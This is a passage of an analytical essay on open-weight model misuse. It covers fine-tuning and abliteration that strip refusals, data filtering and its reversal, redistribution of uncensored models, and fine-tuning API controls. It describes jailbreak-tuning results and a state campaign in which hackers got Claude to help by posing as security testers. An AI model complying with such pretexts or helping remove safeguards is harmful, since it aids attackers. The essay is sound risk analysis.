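METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published its biology thresholds for the "High" level or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI said it had fixed these thresholds internally in advance. METR describes o3 as close to the High level and notes that o3 had beaten expert scores on three of four biology tests. Without the thresholds, outsiders can check that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far o3 was from the level that OpenAI considers dangerous.

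The assumptions about the attacker also leave out some plausible cases, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights.

This conclusion is about models from mid-2025, and open-weight models have improved greatly since then. Raschka estimated that K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best closed models of late 2026, which would make it much more capable than o3. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, according to Forkast. That simulation differed from OpenAI's, but Kimi K3's success is reason enough not to apply the 0% result to current models.

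The explanation for the biology results may still hold after the scores are out of date. If fine-tuning mostly gives access to abilities that a model already has, the danger of a modified model depends mainly on how capable the original model was, and each stronger release gives attackers more abilities to exploit. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level. They also warned that a series of releases could reach it gradually, with no single release adding much risk.

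### Leaving the knowledge out

Since most of the model's ability comes from the developer, the developer could try to limit dangerous abilities by filtering the training data. An attacker would then have to teach the model the missing knowledge, which should take more work than restoring its willingness to answer. *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 paper by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, is still the main test of this idea on language models.

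The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full data. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining set. In the last stage of training, a more selective filter used a small classifier model to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

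Then they tested the models on the same kind of stand-in biology questions that Tamirisa and colleagues had used. Always picking the longest answer gave a score of 46% on this test, well above chance, so the researchers first removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. These models lost no measurable ability on unrelated subjects.

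The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Previous defences had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models improved under this attack but still performed well below the unfiltered model, according to O'Brien (2026). Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text had no effect on them, but it quickly undid an alternative defence that the researchers had added after pretraining. This suggests the filtered models really lacked the knowledge.

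Casper went further in a University of Oxford announcement, saying the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because the scores rose with further training.

Running 10,000 steps is not much of an obstacle in itself either. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50. They say the attack recovered the lost performance, but O'Brien reports less recovery than that, so the $50 seems to have paid for only a partial recovery.

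An attacker may have to spend much more on data than on computing. The biology documents for the attack came from a research project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and test questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars on comparable material. Truly hazardous text might be even harder to assemble, because few people have the expertise to write or select it. But a dataset is as easy to copy as model weights, so only the first group would have to pay to create it.

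### Why filtering did so little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training data roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data hadn't been cut this way. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut seems to have had little effect. The researchers inferred that an attacker might not gain much by putting the data back.

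O'Brien wrote in 2025 that it was hard to reconcile OpenAI's result with the positive ones from his own team and from Anthropic. Differences in how much text each developer removed probably explain much of the conflict. If a fact appears in 40 documents and a developer deletes half of all documents at random, about 20 copies survive, and the chance that all 40 disappear is around one in a trillion. A model can also learn from very little text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

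The comparison with o4-mini is also rough. The two models differ in more than their biology data, and those other differences could have hidden a modest effect. OpenAI had applied a separate filter for hazardous biosecurity text, and the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest that how thoroughly training data is filtered matters a great deal. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving general biology, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects. One method removed whole documents, and another removed individual tokens within them. To predict medical text as well as the largest filtered models, an unfiltered model would need only about 1/30 of the computing with document filtering and less than 1/7,000 with token filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions, and Rathi and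 Radford found it ten times as robust to malicious fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering had a larger effect on their bigger models, which is encouraging for developers, but their biggest had only 1.8 billion weights. They cite another study that found the same pattern in models with up to 5 billion weights. The 2026 follow-up studies have therefore used smaller language models than *Deep Ignorance* did, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 400 times larger than the models in that paper.

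Maiwald and colleagues also show that fine-tuning can undo data filtering even when the filtering has a stronger effect. They filtered the training data of models that work with protein sequences instead of text. Larger models lost more ability, and restoring it cost more. Even so, fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the largest model's ability for about $80 of computing. That model had 3 billion weights. This test was the best case for an attacker, because the models were fine-tuned on exactly the data that the researchers had removed.

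### Facts, habits and coding skills

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues hypothesise that filtering training data works best on precise knowledge that appears in few documents. A model can hardly guess the result of an obscure experiment, so removing the papers that report it leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Filtering has less effect on refusal habits, because a model can learn to be rude or to agree to a request from ordinary text. This could explain why other researchers had much less success when they filtered out toxic text. After safety training, some of those filtered models were easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones, perhaps because they had seen too little harmful text to recognise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

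The gap may not be permanent even in science. One reader of O'Brien's posts objected that a model with a good general knowledge of chemistry and physics might work out the missing parts. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to test this properly. If models became able to do this, a developer could prevent it only by removing so much ordinary science that the model would be much less useful.

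Hacking already poses this problem. Repairing a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding as exploiting it, and lessons about both appear throughout ordinary programming material. A model can also improve at hacking without reading anything about attacks, by writing code and seeing what happens. Removing all of this from training would damage the coding ability that customers pay for.

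Moonshot's results with K3.1 Pro are consistent with this. On the company's internal test, filtering doubled the failure rate, but the model still succeeded four times out of five. The text that Moonshot removed came from "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and post-training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro therefore probably retained whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in its original pretraining. O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak" and worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. The test doesn't show how well a thorough filter would work for cybersecurity, since Moonshot seems to have started filtering only after most of the learning had taken place.

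### When the user supplies the missing text

Suppose the public library's model had never seen any text about local floods. Fine-tuning it to be more forthcoming wouldn't teach it when the river last burst its banks. But if a librarian pasted in the newspaper report from that week, the model could still use its general reading ability to summarise the report, compare it with others and answer questions about the damage.

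*Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped models from using the abstract. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either defence alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

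The paper played down this weakness in 2025, arguing that a person who can find the right document can read it without a model, so the model would add little uplift. O'Brien now thinks that his paper was too optimistic about filtering and that this argument relied too much on the chatbots of the time. He gives his own work as a counterexample, because he knows how to program but still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, a model that can plan and troubleshoot a long project might help a great deal even if the user has to provide the background reading.

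How much protection remains depends on the user's expertise. A novice may not know which papers to look for or how to judge whether they are sound, although a model with a search tool could partly help with this. A trained biologist may already have the papers. O'Brien argues that a robust defence would have to stop a model both from learning the dangerous material and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. He doesn't think developers can achieve this by scaling up known techniques, and he expects aggressive filtering to work only for a time as models become more capable.

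## Who the attackers are and what they need

Premise 3 is that some people want to misuse a modified model and are able to. Misuse requires someone to modify the model, someone to own or rent machines that can run it, and someone who intends the harm. These can be three different people, so few attackers have to do everything themselves.

### Six kinds of user

Many people who weaken a model's safeguards mean no harm. One example is a careless developer, such as a public library that fine-tunes a model on its old correspondence to provide a useful service. Any misuse would come from the library's readers. Attackers can also target such developers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who slip harmful examples into someone else's training data, or who publish a model add-on that contains hidden behaviour.

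Curious downloaders want a model that doesn't refuse, whether because refusals irritate them, because they object on principle, or because they want pornography. The developer of a free tool that automates abliteration objects to a few large companies deciding what AI models may say, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Other people want modified models for work. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and police could use them to simulate a terrorist plot.

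A criminal usually wants money, so a model only has to earn more than it costs. On one cybercrime forum, a user asked how to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended the abliteration tool. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found only 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, though public listings are only one sign of use. Experienced members were giving newcomers detailed instructions for building cheap substitutes for the malicious chatbots that other criminals sell.

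Lone violent actors and small groups have strong intent but usually little technical skill. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, worries more that a model will help them through the problems that stop beginners than that it will give them a secret formula. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have planned an attack with an "uncensored" AI, but nobody seems to have confirmed this. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit, has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. That count covers AI tools in general, so it isn't evidence that attackers need a modified model.

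A well-funded organisation might be a large fraud business, an armed group or a company with lawful aims. OpenAI assumed an attacker of this kind for gpt-oss, with a seven-figure computing budget. States have more money, and many also have their own scientists, hackers and intelligence services.

| User | Goal | Skill | Money | Best alternative to an open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless developer | A useful product | Moderate | Modest to large | A closed model, perhaps through a fine-tuning API |
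| Curious downloader | Answers without refusals, privacy | Low | A home computer | Jailbreaking a chatbot, or doing without |
| Criminal | Profit | Low to high | Whatever the crime will repay | Jailbreaks, stolen accounts, hired help |
| Lone actor or small group | Violence | Usually low | Little | Ordinary chatbots, manuals, online contacts |
| Well-funded organisation | Varies | High, or hired | Millions of dollars | Specialists, many accounts on closed models |
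| State | Espionage, sabotage, military advantage | Very high in the strongest states | Effectively unlimited for this purpose | Its own models and experts |

### What each level of access allows

A company that hosts a model receives every prompt users send, so it can block misuse and report it. CBS News reported that Anthropic did both after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. But companies other than the developer can host an open-weight model. Seven companies were already selling access to Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published its weights (Willison, 2026). Each company decides what to monitor, and Moonshot sees only the customers of its own service.

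Even at this level, users can get much of what safety training is meant to prevent. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, describes a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. His team graded nearly 2,500 replies to requests for help with terrorism, each a single question with no follow-up. The models complied 17% of the time when the request stated a harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher making the same request. Two modified models in the sample complied with 89% and 100% of requests. A violent person can therefore get past many refusals by lying about his reasons, without tampering with a model. A modified model would let him get past most or all of the rest without lying.

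With a fine-tuning API, the customer can change the model's behaviour, but the developer can inspect the training examples.

A customer who rents machines can install a downloaded model and modify it freely. The cloud company knows who is paying, how many accelerators (the specialised chips that run large models) they are using and for how long, but it would not normally read the prompts. Payment records are less useful when the customer uses a front company or a stolen credit card. Hadley wants the companies that run models for others to check customers who operate modified models at scale, which seems more practical than asking the companies to read everything.

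A user who runs a private copy on their own hardware avoids these observers. No provider is there to keep logs, close the user's account or raise the alarm, as Anthropic could. The download site may have a record, but it would look the same for a hobbyist and a murderer. Other parts of a crime, such as purchases, messages to accomplices and victims' complaints, are still visible, and police who seize the computer may find the conversations on it.

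### One person modifies, many download

Abliteration used to require some knowledge of a model's internals, but since late 2025 a free tool has reduced it to a command or two. Financial Times reporters used the tool on Meta's Llama 3.3 and finished in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The tool works less predictably on the largest models, where Hadley describes the process as uncertain and often damaging to performance.

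*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), the most detailed survey of modified models so far, shows the tool's effect on supply. People published about 89 newly modified models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of accounts that had produced at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

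Most users don't need even the simple tool, because other people do the work in stages. A producer removes a model's refusals. A redistributor compresses the modified model to run on ordinary computers and uploads it. An application developer may then add a chat window. Only 24% of the producers that 10a Labs identified also redistributed models, and the company saw no sign that the two groups coordinated. Redistributors take publicly available models, and some accept requests.

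The stages differ in how many people they involve. Of the producers, 61% published a single model. Redistribution is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, which is more than nine per model, compared with an average of 2.4. The last stage reaches people with no technical skill. Of 1,643 applications built around uncensored models on the code-sharing site GitHub, 110 mention Telegram, where a user only has to message a bot.

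Businesses also take part. One commercial AI service commissioned a modified model from a well-known hobbyist and charges 20 US cents per million input tokens for access to it. Volunteers then made 73 more versions of the model.

Because of this division of labour, platforms can affect more users by removing a busy redistributor than by removing one of a thousand producers. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the company took down a modified version of GLM 5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive hacking. The same creator kept other models on the site and was advertising an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro within about a week of that model's release. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey,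 accepts that determined criminals could do the work themselves but thinks mass distribution is a different matter.

Removing a model from a hosting platform probably does more to make it harder for casual users to get than to eliminate it. One of the three largest redistributors has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, but 10a Labs reports that copies of the redistributor's 936 uploads persist elsewhere. The developer of the abliteration tool has said he is preparing for platforms to ban such models.

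People who download a modified model also have to trust the strangers who made it. The hidden behaviour that Li and colleagues describe could be in that model too, and a criminal who runs it has few places to report a problem.

### What the counts measure

Several organisations counted modified models in 2026. Their figures look as if they should agree, but they counted different things:

| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
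|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Keyword searches and known producers' pages, then sorting by an AI model | 3,471 original models, 12,360 entries in all |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged with any of three terms for missing safeguards | Over 6,500 |
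| CBS News | Second half of 2026 | Search results for "abliterated" | Over 8,000 |

The 12,360 entries consist of the 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 harmful datasets, so treating the total as a number of models counts many of them three or four times. The total also includes models modified by fine-tuning, whereas a search for "abliterated" mostly finds one technique. 10a Labs had GPT-5 sort 17,727 search results once and didn't check its decisions against human ones, so the error rate is unknown. A keyword search also misses modified models whose names don't suggest the modification.

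The growth trend is more reliable than any single total. A tenfold rise since 2024 would be hard to explain by changes in labelling alone, and 10a Labs' monthly figures also show growth.

Lin and colleagues (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models by starting with a small set of known ones and tracing which other models and datasets were connected to them. They define a model as uncensored if it lacks safeguards for any reason. That is a reasonable thing to study, but it makes their count a poor measure of tampering. The most popular model they counted, with over 19 million downloads, was the original Mistral 7B, which Mistral had released without safeguards.

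The most often quoted download figure is 13 million, for models made with one abliteration tool. It comes from the tool's author, who has an interest in a high number, and works out to roughly 2 million downloads a month over the half-year after the tool's release. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and found more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026, or about 100 million a month. The modified models' downloads are therefore equal to about 2% of that average, and probably less of the current monthly total, since open models have become more popular.

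Download counts are an unreliable measure of how many people use a model. One person may download the same model onto three machines, or try ten models and delete them all, and automated systems download models too. The count can also be too low, because a single copy behind a Telegram bot could serve thousands of people who never downloaded anything.

Evidence of actual crimes has to come from investigations and court cases, because a download is not itself a crime. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 GitHub applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, including nine dedicated malware generators, and called the rest ambiguous. General chatbots were the most common type, at 37%. Together, the applications had about 11,600 "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or seven each on average. That suggests most of them attracted very little interest, whatever their developers intended.

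### Which models fit on which machines

A model's weights have to fit in memory before it can run at a useful speed. The space they need is:

gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually train a model with 16 bits per weight. Redistributors often compress it to about 4, which loses some accuracy. A 27-billion-weight model at 4 bits needs 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB of memory, so it fits on a good home graphics card with a little room to spare. An 8-billion-weight model needs 4 GB and runs on many laptops, which probably helps explain why 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' survey have between 3 and 8 billion weights.

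Kimi K3 is about a hundred times larger than the 27-billion-weight model. Moonshot AI's own description of the model, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format, which would take up 1,400 GB. The published files total about 1,560 GB, presumably because the format also stores scaling factors and keeps some parts at higher precision. A common type of high-end accelerator has 141 GB of memory. Eleven of them hold only 1,551 GB, so storing the weights alone takes twelve.

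In practice the number is higher, because the model also needs memory for the conversation. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page reported needing sixteen of these accelerators, in two linked machines, with about 103 GB of weights on each. Moonshot recommended 64 or more, according to the cloud company Northflank, though that advice is for services with many customers.

| Model | Weights in memory | Hardware |
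|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, 4-bit | 4 GB | A laptop |
| 27 billion weights, 4-bit | 13.5 GB | One good home graphics card |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 555 GB | More than four 141 GB accelerators |
| Kimi K3 | About 1,560 GB | Twelve to hold it, sixteen in the reported installation |

Kimi K2.6 just fits on four accelerators, with 9 GB left over. *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, the page for a reduced version of the model, explains that this is too little memory for a usable conversation. The reduced version is meant for people who have exactly four accelerators.

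If each accelerator rents for $3 an hour, sixteen would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for a month of continuous use. The reported installation produced about 17 tokens a second for a single user, which works out to almost $800 per million tokens. Most companies that host Kimi K3 charge $15 per million. With 54 requests at once, the installation produced 147 tokens a second in total, and the cost fell to about $90 per million. Newer accelerators would do considerably better, but running a very large model for one person would still cost much more per token than sharing it among many.

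A patient person could also run Kimi K3 slowly by leaving its weights on a disk and reading in only those each token needs. The model uses 104 billion weights per token, about 52 GB, and the selection changes from token to token. If the disk delivered 7 GB a second, each token would take about seven seconds and a 500-token answer about an hour. Kimi K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning would add ten hours. This might be fast enough for someone with a few questions, but hardly for someone who wants the model to work through a long project by trial and error.

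Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* says open release lets anyone "with sufficient hardware" run a model privately. Almost no individual currently has enough hardware for the strongest models. A lone actor can run a small model in complete privacy but needs someone else's machines to run a very large one. A criminal with steady income can rent enough accelerators for a large model when the work justifies it. Well-funded organisations and states can buy them.

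Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model, because the training program also has to store its updates and intermediate results. But only the producer needs this extra memory, and only once.

Hadley calls size a "logistics barrier rather than a safety property", and he is right that the barrier could fall quickly. Hardware gets cheaper, and developers can train a small model to imitate a large one and keep much of its ability. For now, size makes the lag on a home computer longer than Raschka's two months for K3.1 Pro, but that lag isn't permanent.

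### For whom an open model changes most

The comparison behind marginal risk also works for a single attacker:

gain = value of his best option with the release − value of his best option without it

"Value" here includes both the quality of the help and the chance of staying undetected. If an attacker already has a better option, he gains nothing from the new model, however dangerous it is.

A strong state may therefore gain little from a released model. It can train its own model without refusals or get one from its companies, and it employs people who know more about weapons and hacking than current tests measure. OpenAI left such attackers out of its gpt-oss study for the same reason. A release could still save a state some money, or make an operation harder to trace because everyone else has the same model. States without a leading AI developer have more to gain. Hadley considers this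 a benefit of open models because these states can run capable systems under their own laws. However, some of them may have hostile uses in mind.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* criticizes security analysts for focusing by default on rivalry between states and paying less attention to the freely available models that smaller actors use. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) also focuses on malicious non-state groups.

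Researchers disagree more about how much terrorists gain. In a paper that Hadley answers, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argued that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that they have always preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also forecasts effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Hadley accepts nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a modified frontier model on private hardware comes close to "an ideal terrorist technology" because it is cheap, simple, adaptable and unobserved.

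Hardware costs weaken this version of his argument, because a frontier model won't run on a cheap computer. His description fits either the small models that lone actors can already run, which give more limited help, or a future in which much stronger models run at home. His point about privacy is stronger. People who plan violence may talk to a model for months, and an account on a commercial service gives the company many chances to notice. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, is particularly concerned about the cheerful encouragement that some abliterated models give to users with nobody else to talk to, and a model can give that encouragement without being at the frontier.

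Broekaret and Clarke add that anything that makes planning easier is especially useful to followers of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, because both groups are so decentralised. They, too, are dismissive of predictions of chaos.

The latest open-weight models probably make the most difference to organisations that can afford to run a large model and have the expertise to use its answers, but could not train a comparable one themselves and have strong reasons to avoid a commercial provider. Such an organisation might be a large criminal business or a wealthy extremist group. There are far fewer of these than lone individuals. The latest models make less difference to ordinary fraudsters, who can already manage with older ones.

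### A buyer with intent but no skill

Someone who wants to hurt people but can't code and owns only an old laptop could still use a modified version of a very large model by paying a criminal a monthly fee, in cryptocurrency, for chat access. His own skill and money would place him among the lone actors who can run only a small model, but the model he rents needs sixteen accelerators.

A seller can supply the skill and money that an attacker lacks. The seller can download a model that someone else modified, rent the machines and divide the cost among his customers. If the accelerators cost $35,000 a month, 700 subscribers paying $50 a month each would cover them. The six types still describe what attackers want, but an attacker's own skill and money don't firmly limit what he can use if he can buy access from a seller.

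By buying access, he avoids only a provider that would want to stop him. He is still prompting a hosted model, so the seller can read everything he types. The seller could blackmail him, cheat him with a weaker model or turn out to be an undercover police officer. His payments also leave a trail, and the seller depends on a cloud company that could shut the service down. Compared with someone who has a private copy, he gets a stronger model but gives up much of his secrecy.

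An attacker might be able to buy access to a modified model from a company that operates openly, rather than from a criminal. SC Media relayed a TechCrunch report on one such company, which sells access to modified open-weight models, including GLM 5.3, through a web page. The company says it serves security professionals, who need to reproduce what attackers do, and that it is working on ways to prevent violence. It did not yet have robust identity checks when the report appeared.

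Renting the model does not give the man the judgement to tell a good answer from a bad one. The model can explain a step again or suggest why something failed, which is the kind of help GNET worries about. But if it gives a wrong answer that sounds confident, neither he nor the seller is likely to know. How much his lack of judgement protects other people depends on the crime. If a scam message fails, he loses nothing and can send another, whereas if a laboratory procedure fails, he may have no idea what went wrong.

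## What changes when the developer controls fine-tuning

When a customer uploads examples to a fine-tuning API, the developer trains a private copy of the model on its own servers, where the customer can use it. This training can weaken the model's refusals, just as it can with a downloaded model. But the developer can read the examples, reject the job, test the resulting model and close the customer's account. A developer that releases the weights openly gives up nearly all of these controls.

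### One fine-tuning job, stage by stage

Suppose the public library had fine-tuned one of OpenAI's closed models on its old correspondence, instead of a downloaded one.

First, the developer controls who can be a customer. It can ask for a name, a means of payment and a country, and turn people away. According to its published timeline, OpenAI has barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on its platform from starting since May 2026, so the library would have to be an existing fine-tuning customer.

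Next the library uploads its letters and the service screens them. On Microsoft's cloud, which also offers OpenAI's models, the job fails if an automated check finds harmful content above a set level of severity. Microsoft tells the customer which kinds of harm the check found, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't charge for the failed job. Screening can also stop harmless customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user insists that OpenAI rejected a clean file, and another complains that a data set they had spent time and money on was blocked a month later.

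The developer also limits the training itself. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists three models the library could fine-tune, GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions. The library has to use the training methods OpenAI provides. It never receives the weights, so it couldn't abliterate the model or go on training it elsewhere.

When training ends, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many answers in any one category fail. This could catch accidental erosion of safeguards that the library's staff would miss. The categories include hate, self-harm, sexual content involving minors and advice on illegal acts. None is specifically about biological weapons or hacking, so the category for illegal acts presumably has to cover both.

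Once the library's readers are using the model, the developer can filter their requests and the model's replies. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk and may hold back a reply while it runs further checks. An organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests gets errors and a warning by email, and loses access if it continues past a deadline, usually seven days. If the library attaches an anonymous identifier to each reader, which OpenAI recommends but doesn't require, OpenAI could block one person instead of the whole library. This process may not fully apply to the models that customers can fine-tune, such as GPT-4.1, which is older than GPT-5.

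A filter that checks each request separately fails to catch misuse spread over many requests. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The researchers argue for monitoring all of an account's requests together. Such monitoring works less well against people who keep changing accounts.

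If monitoring reveals serious misuse, the developer can ban the customer. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The developer can also withdraw the model, which disables every fine-tuned version of it.

| Stage | What a closed developer can do | What remains after an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Choose its customers | Nothing, once copies circulate |
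| Screening of training data | Read the examples and refuse the job | Nothing |
| Limits on training | Choose the models and methods | Nothing |
| Tests of the tuned model | Test every customer's version before use | Test its own modified version before release |
| Filters during use | Block requests and replies | Filters that users can switch off |
| Monitoring | Review an account's whole history | Monitoring of its own hosted service only |
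| Bans | Cut off a customer | Bans from its own hosted service only |
| Withdrawal | Shut down the model and all its versions | An end to its own distribution |

### Who still offers fine-tuning

The large American developers now offer little fine-tuning of their best models. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. In July 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from January 6, 2027 the remaining customers won't be able to start new jobs. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models.

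Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models, on somewhat different terms. In May 2026 it listed reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as "gated GA", meaning a finished product that only approved customers can use. In an earlier blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), it promised current customers more time to fine-tune those two older models. So some fine-tuning of OpenAI's models may continue through Microsoft after OpenAI closes its own service.

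Anthropic has been more cautious from the start. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Amazon's cloud as the only managed service for fine-tuning a Claude model, and the model offered was Anthropic's smallest. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists Claude 3 Haiku for Anthropic, alongside several of Amazon's own Nova models.

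Google's terms are harder to establish. In spring 2026, a customer asked on Google's forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, what would replace the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro his business relied on. In another post, *Allowlist request*, a user asked to join a restricted trial of fine-tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. By June, Google's documentation also listed Gemini 3.5 Flash for fine-tuning, according to *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), but this needs confirmation because its publisher, StreamingMeme, is a news aggregator. If this is right, Google is the most generous of the three, though Flash is its faster and cheaper line.

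The strongest model that anyone can fine-tune without permission is therefore probably open-weight. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind the best closed models, while the version of GPT-4.1 that OpenAI's customers can fine-tune dates from April 2025. The restrictions also affect honest customers. If the library wanted to adapt a current model to its own correspondence, it would have good reason to choose an open one.

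### Checks that failed

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a non-profit in California, showed in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that these controls could fail. They found that customers of fine-tuning services could make models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comply with almost any harmful request. They tested the most powerful models that each company then let customers fine-tune, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. At the time, OpenAI and AWS screened training data, but Google's Vertex AI service did not.

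Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any fine-tunable model also means releasing its "evil twin", an equally capable model with no safeguards. This is a sensible assumption for a developer deciding what to test before release, and OpenAI made the same assumption when it attacked gpt-oss. However, it overstates the similarity between open and closed models. A closed model stays on the developer's servers after fine-tuning, so an attacker can use it only until the developer notices and can't share the model file.

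*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the usual defences as screening the data, testing the tuned model and moderating it during use. It warns that a harmful data set can look innocuous and that the resulting model can behave well in tests. Passing the first two checks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Moderation has an advantage because it examines the harmful reply itself, however the model came to produce it.

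Several imperfect checks together can still stop most attempts. If three checks each caught 80% of malicious jobs, and their failures were unrelated, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of such jobs would get past all three. But someone who could try 100 times from new accounts would then have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.008)^100 ≈ 0.55

In practice, failures of the three checks are probably related, because an attacker who knows about all three will try to get past all of them. The developer's odds may therefore be worse than if the checks failed independently. Identity checks matter more than they might seem to, because they make it harder for a banned user to return.

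The clearest change since the FAR.AI work is that fewer people can fine-tune fewer models. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. OpenAI doesn't mention safety in its published timeline, and its reasons may be commercial. Microsoft restricts GPT-5 fine-tuning to approved customers. Claude 3 Haiku is still available, but it is now so far behind newer models that removing its refusals gives an attacker much less than it once did. These changes don't show that the screening has improved.

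### What Anthropic caught, and when

People also misuse closed models without fine-tuning them, and the best public evidence on how well developers detect this comes from Anthropic. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed a hacking campaign that it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The hackers got Claude to help by claiming that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

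Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because it generated so much activity. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious requests, and began building a system to detect such attacks earlier.

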